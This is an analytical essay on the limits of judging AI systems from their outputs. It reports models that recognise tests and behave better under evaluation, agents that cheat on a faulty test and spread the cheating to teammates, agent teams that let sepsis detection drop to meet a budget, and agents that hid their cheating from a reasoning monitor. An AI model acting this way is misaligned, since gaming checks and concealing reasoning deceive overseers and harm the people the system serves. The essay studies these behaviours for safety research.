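A developer can record every output of a system, so common failures are easy to count, but testing can easily miss rare ones. Suppose one system loses a customer £10 in one conversation in a thousand, and another loses a customer £10 million in one conversation in a billion. Both lose an average of 1p per conversation. In a million test conversations, the first system would show about a thousand losses, while the second would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of showing any.

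An engineer worried that a plate may crack can calculate the stresses point by point, but nobody can do the equivalent for a language model. A designer can instead cap the damage. If no single payment can exceed £1,000, the second system's average loss falls to a ten-thousandth of a penny, and nobody needs to know how often it goes wrong. This works for payments, but there is no obvious cap on the harm from bad advice.

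Averages can also hide who is worse off. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had AI agents and people choose between roads that slow down as they fill up. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the average journey took 71 minutes, but the agents averaged 80 and the people 44. If each agent were driving somebody to work, its user would want to know the agents' average as well as the overall one.

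### Relations that hold for any policy

The path test for incentives and the bound on selection apply to both honest and deceptive policies, so neither can show which kind training has produced. The momentum balance has the same limitation. It holds for good and bad pumps, and an engineer tells them apart by measuring pressures and speeds at the inlet and outlet. Designers of trained systems can likewise combine a general relation with measured behaviour. This is a fair reply, but telling the policies apart then depends entirely on the measurements, which have to match what the system will do in use.

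### A system that can recognise a test

A trained model is easier to measure than a pump in one respect. A developer can copy it, run the copy and start again from exactly the same state, so testing doesn't wear it out. But unlike the fluid in a pump, an AI system may detect from its input that someone is evaluating it.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's activations that went with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this pattern as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

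An agent's behaviour can depend on how someone describes its situation even when no one is testing it. Ezaki and colleagues gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching while the others stayed. The wording of a prompt is therefore a boundary condition, and a rate measured under one wording may not hold under another.

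Researchers could answer the objection for Sonnet 4.5, but only by working inside the model. Even then, Google DeepMind warns, they have to check that the behaviour changed because the model no longer recognised the test, and not as a side effect of altering its internal numbers. Designers who work only from the outside have no equally direct remedy. The premise that measurement doesn't affect behaviour is false for any behaviour that a system might change under test.

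### When agents work together

Agents pass outputs to one another the way adjoining control volumes pass water, but no law determines how an agent responds to what it receives.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between options to complete eight jobs. Every agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition all nine members of a group saw the same number, and in the other each saw a different one. Across the 24 groups in each condition, the two conditions used exactly the same prompts, so testing agents individually could not have revealed a difference between them. With the model Sol, the total requests for option A were also nearly equal, at 160 of 216 when the numbers were the same and 158 when they differed. Yet no group with a common number completed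 all eight jobs, while nine of the groups with different numbers did.

Vaid measured how agents influence one another's cheating in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. The cheating rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, and 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

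These figures show that adding up single-agent results can badly underestimate cheating. Suppose 16 agents each start with a 7 per cent chance of cheating. Simple addition gives about one cheat per round. But the chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round is 69 per cent, and nearly all the others will cheat too if they see a cheat accepted. The expected rate in the second round is about 66 per cent, more than nine times the rate for agents on their own.

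Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. When agents received the same warning, 20 per cent cheated if the cheat had no label and 82 per cent if it was labelled "accepted".

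Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always worked honestly. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, 30 per cent of the other agents were cheating within a few rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

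These findings may not generalise far. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also hard to interpret. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. But the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged them without being the cause.

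Designers can still do a boundary analysis of a team if they measure how agents respond to one another. Cheating grows if each cheat causes more than one further cheat, and otherwise tends to die out, as with the gain around a feedback loop. In Vaid's networks, an agent had on average about 4.5 neighbours that were free to cheat, and an agent with a cheating neighbour was 42 percentage points more likely to cheat. One cheat could therefore lead to as many as 4.5 × 0.42 = 1.9 others. If each agent's work reached only two such neighbours, the figure would be 0.84. A designer could use this calculation to choose a network's layout without knowing how the agents work internally. The weak point is the 42-point rise, which applies to one model and one way of presenting the work. With "accepted" labels, the rise is about 90 points, and two neighbours are enough for cheating to spread.

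A team can also do harm even when every agent does its own job properly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget was enough to treat only 14. The agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending, and the experiment measured which they chose.

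Teams chose to save more money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and its safety score was the share of recommendations that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A designer who had measured the gap on one task would have badly misjudged it on the other.

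Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read records of the sepsis runs and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all of this less often than single agents, and the difference statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap. The link was much weaker for the news task. Staying within an assigned module is sensible for a coder, but it often left nobody checking the whole program.

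Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any module. This restored safety to roughly the single agent's level on both tasks, except with Opus 4.6 on the news task, where it closed only part of the gap. In control-volume terms, the safety lead's job was to draw a surface around the whole program, while the others had surfaces around its parts.

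Teams do even worse when their members serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent acting for all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The single agent produced better results for the group in every environment. As a personal assistant, it fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the teams. Agents in the teams overrode one another's actions, stalled as the teams grew, and made things up. A designer can avoid these problems by using a single agent when one is enough, but not if the other agents belong to other people.

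### Opening the box

A trained system's behaviour alone can't determine both its goal and its model of the world. So why not study the inside instead?

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on the most ambitious version of that idea, trying to break a network into understandable components and explain how they produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had moved to safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating parts of a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs production monitors built on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, when its team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering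 still felt "far out of reach".

This gives some support to boundary analysis. Developers are releasing models now, and if the full explanation isn't coming soon, they need methods that work without it. But Lindsey's reasons for the change count against relying on the boundary alone, because as models do more of their thinking internally, their outputs reveal less about it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

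Researchers who examined only part of a model's internals have already found things that its outputs did not show. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe a set of its internal numbers in words and another copy to recover the numbers from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes, small classifiers that read internal numbers, to detect the hacking as it happens. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods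 tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, though a designer who judged these models by their answers would have thought it was gone.

Readings like these can also be misleading. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians would.

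Researchers still disagree about how far off full explanation is. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises work by Goodfire suggesting that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers assumed. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, and most neurons had one recognisable function. However, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to predict what a billion of them will do together on a new input.

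Opening the box in part is better seen as completing a boundary analysis than as competing with it. An engineer who drills into the step of a widening pipe to measure the pressure gets the one number missing from the balance, without solving the flow. A probe that reads a model's internal numbers can do the same. The agent discussed earlier cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs, and picking the best of ten results gave a bound of 8 per cent. If a probe flags nine cheats in ten and the developer discards flagged runs before choosing, unflagged cheats make up 0.08 per cent of runs and the bound falls to 0.8 per cent. However, the developer must not train the model against the probe. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which developers added a monitor of written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. A probe may be harder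 to fool, but training against it would also reward concealment.

### Systems that nobody has built yet

In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi gave a more general reason to doubt comparisons with engineering. Engineers usually make progress by trying a solution, seeing how it fails and improving it. Scientists propose a theory and check it against the world. Shimi argued that neither method works in the normal way in alignment, because the systems researchers most want to make safe, those with at least human-level abilities, did not exist. He compared the task to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Researchers could experiment on weaker systems, but they would need a reason to think the results carry over, and with a dangerous enough system they might get only one attempt.

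Shimi suggested borrowing from theoretical computer science, where researchers learn a good deal about problems they can't solve. If they prove that an easy version of a problem has no solution, for instance, then neither does a harder version that contains it. Some impossibility results about trained systems also apply to future ones. For example, behaviour alone can't distinguish a competent agent from one with the opposite goal and perverse planning, however capable systems become. Experimental results, such as measured rates of cheating, may not hold for future systems.

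Today's systems have weakened Shimi's objection considerably. Models now recognise tests, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study these problems directly and try remedies, as Srinivasan and colleagues did with at least nine ways of organising a team. Developers can also apply what they learn from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models, and cites experience with earlier models as one reason.

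It is still uncertain whether results from the current model will hold for the next. Aircraft designers also test small models of aircraft that nobody has built, but they know from theory that the flow around the small model will behave like the flow around the full-size aircraft if a few ratios match. One is the Reynolds number, which compares the effects of a fluid's inertia and its viscosity. Alignment researchers have no such numbers. In the team experiments, the most capable model had the largest safety gap on one task and the smallest on another, so the weaker models gave no usable trend. Anthropic says its own argument has limitations, including that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.
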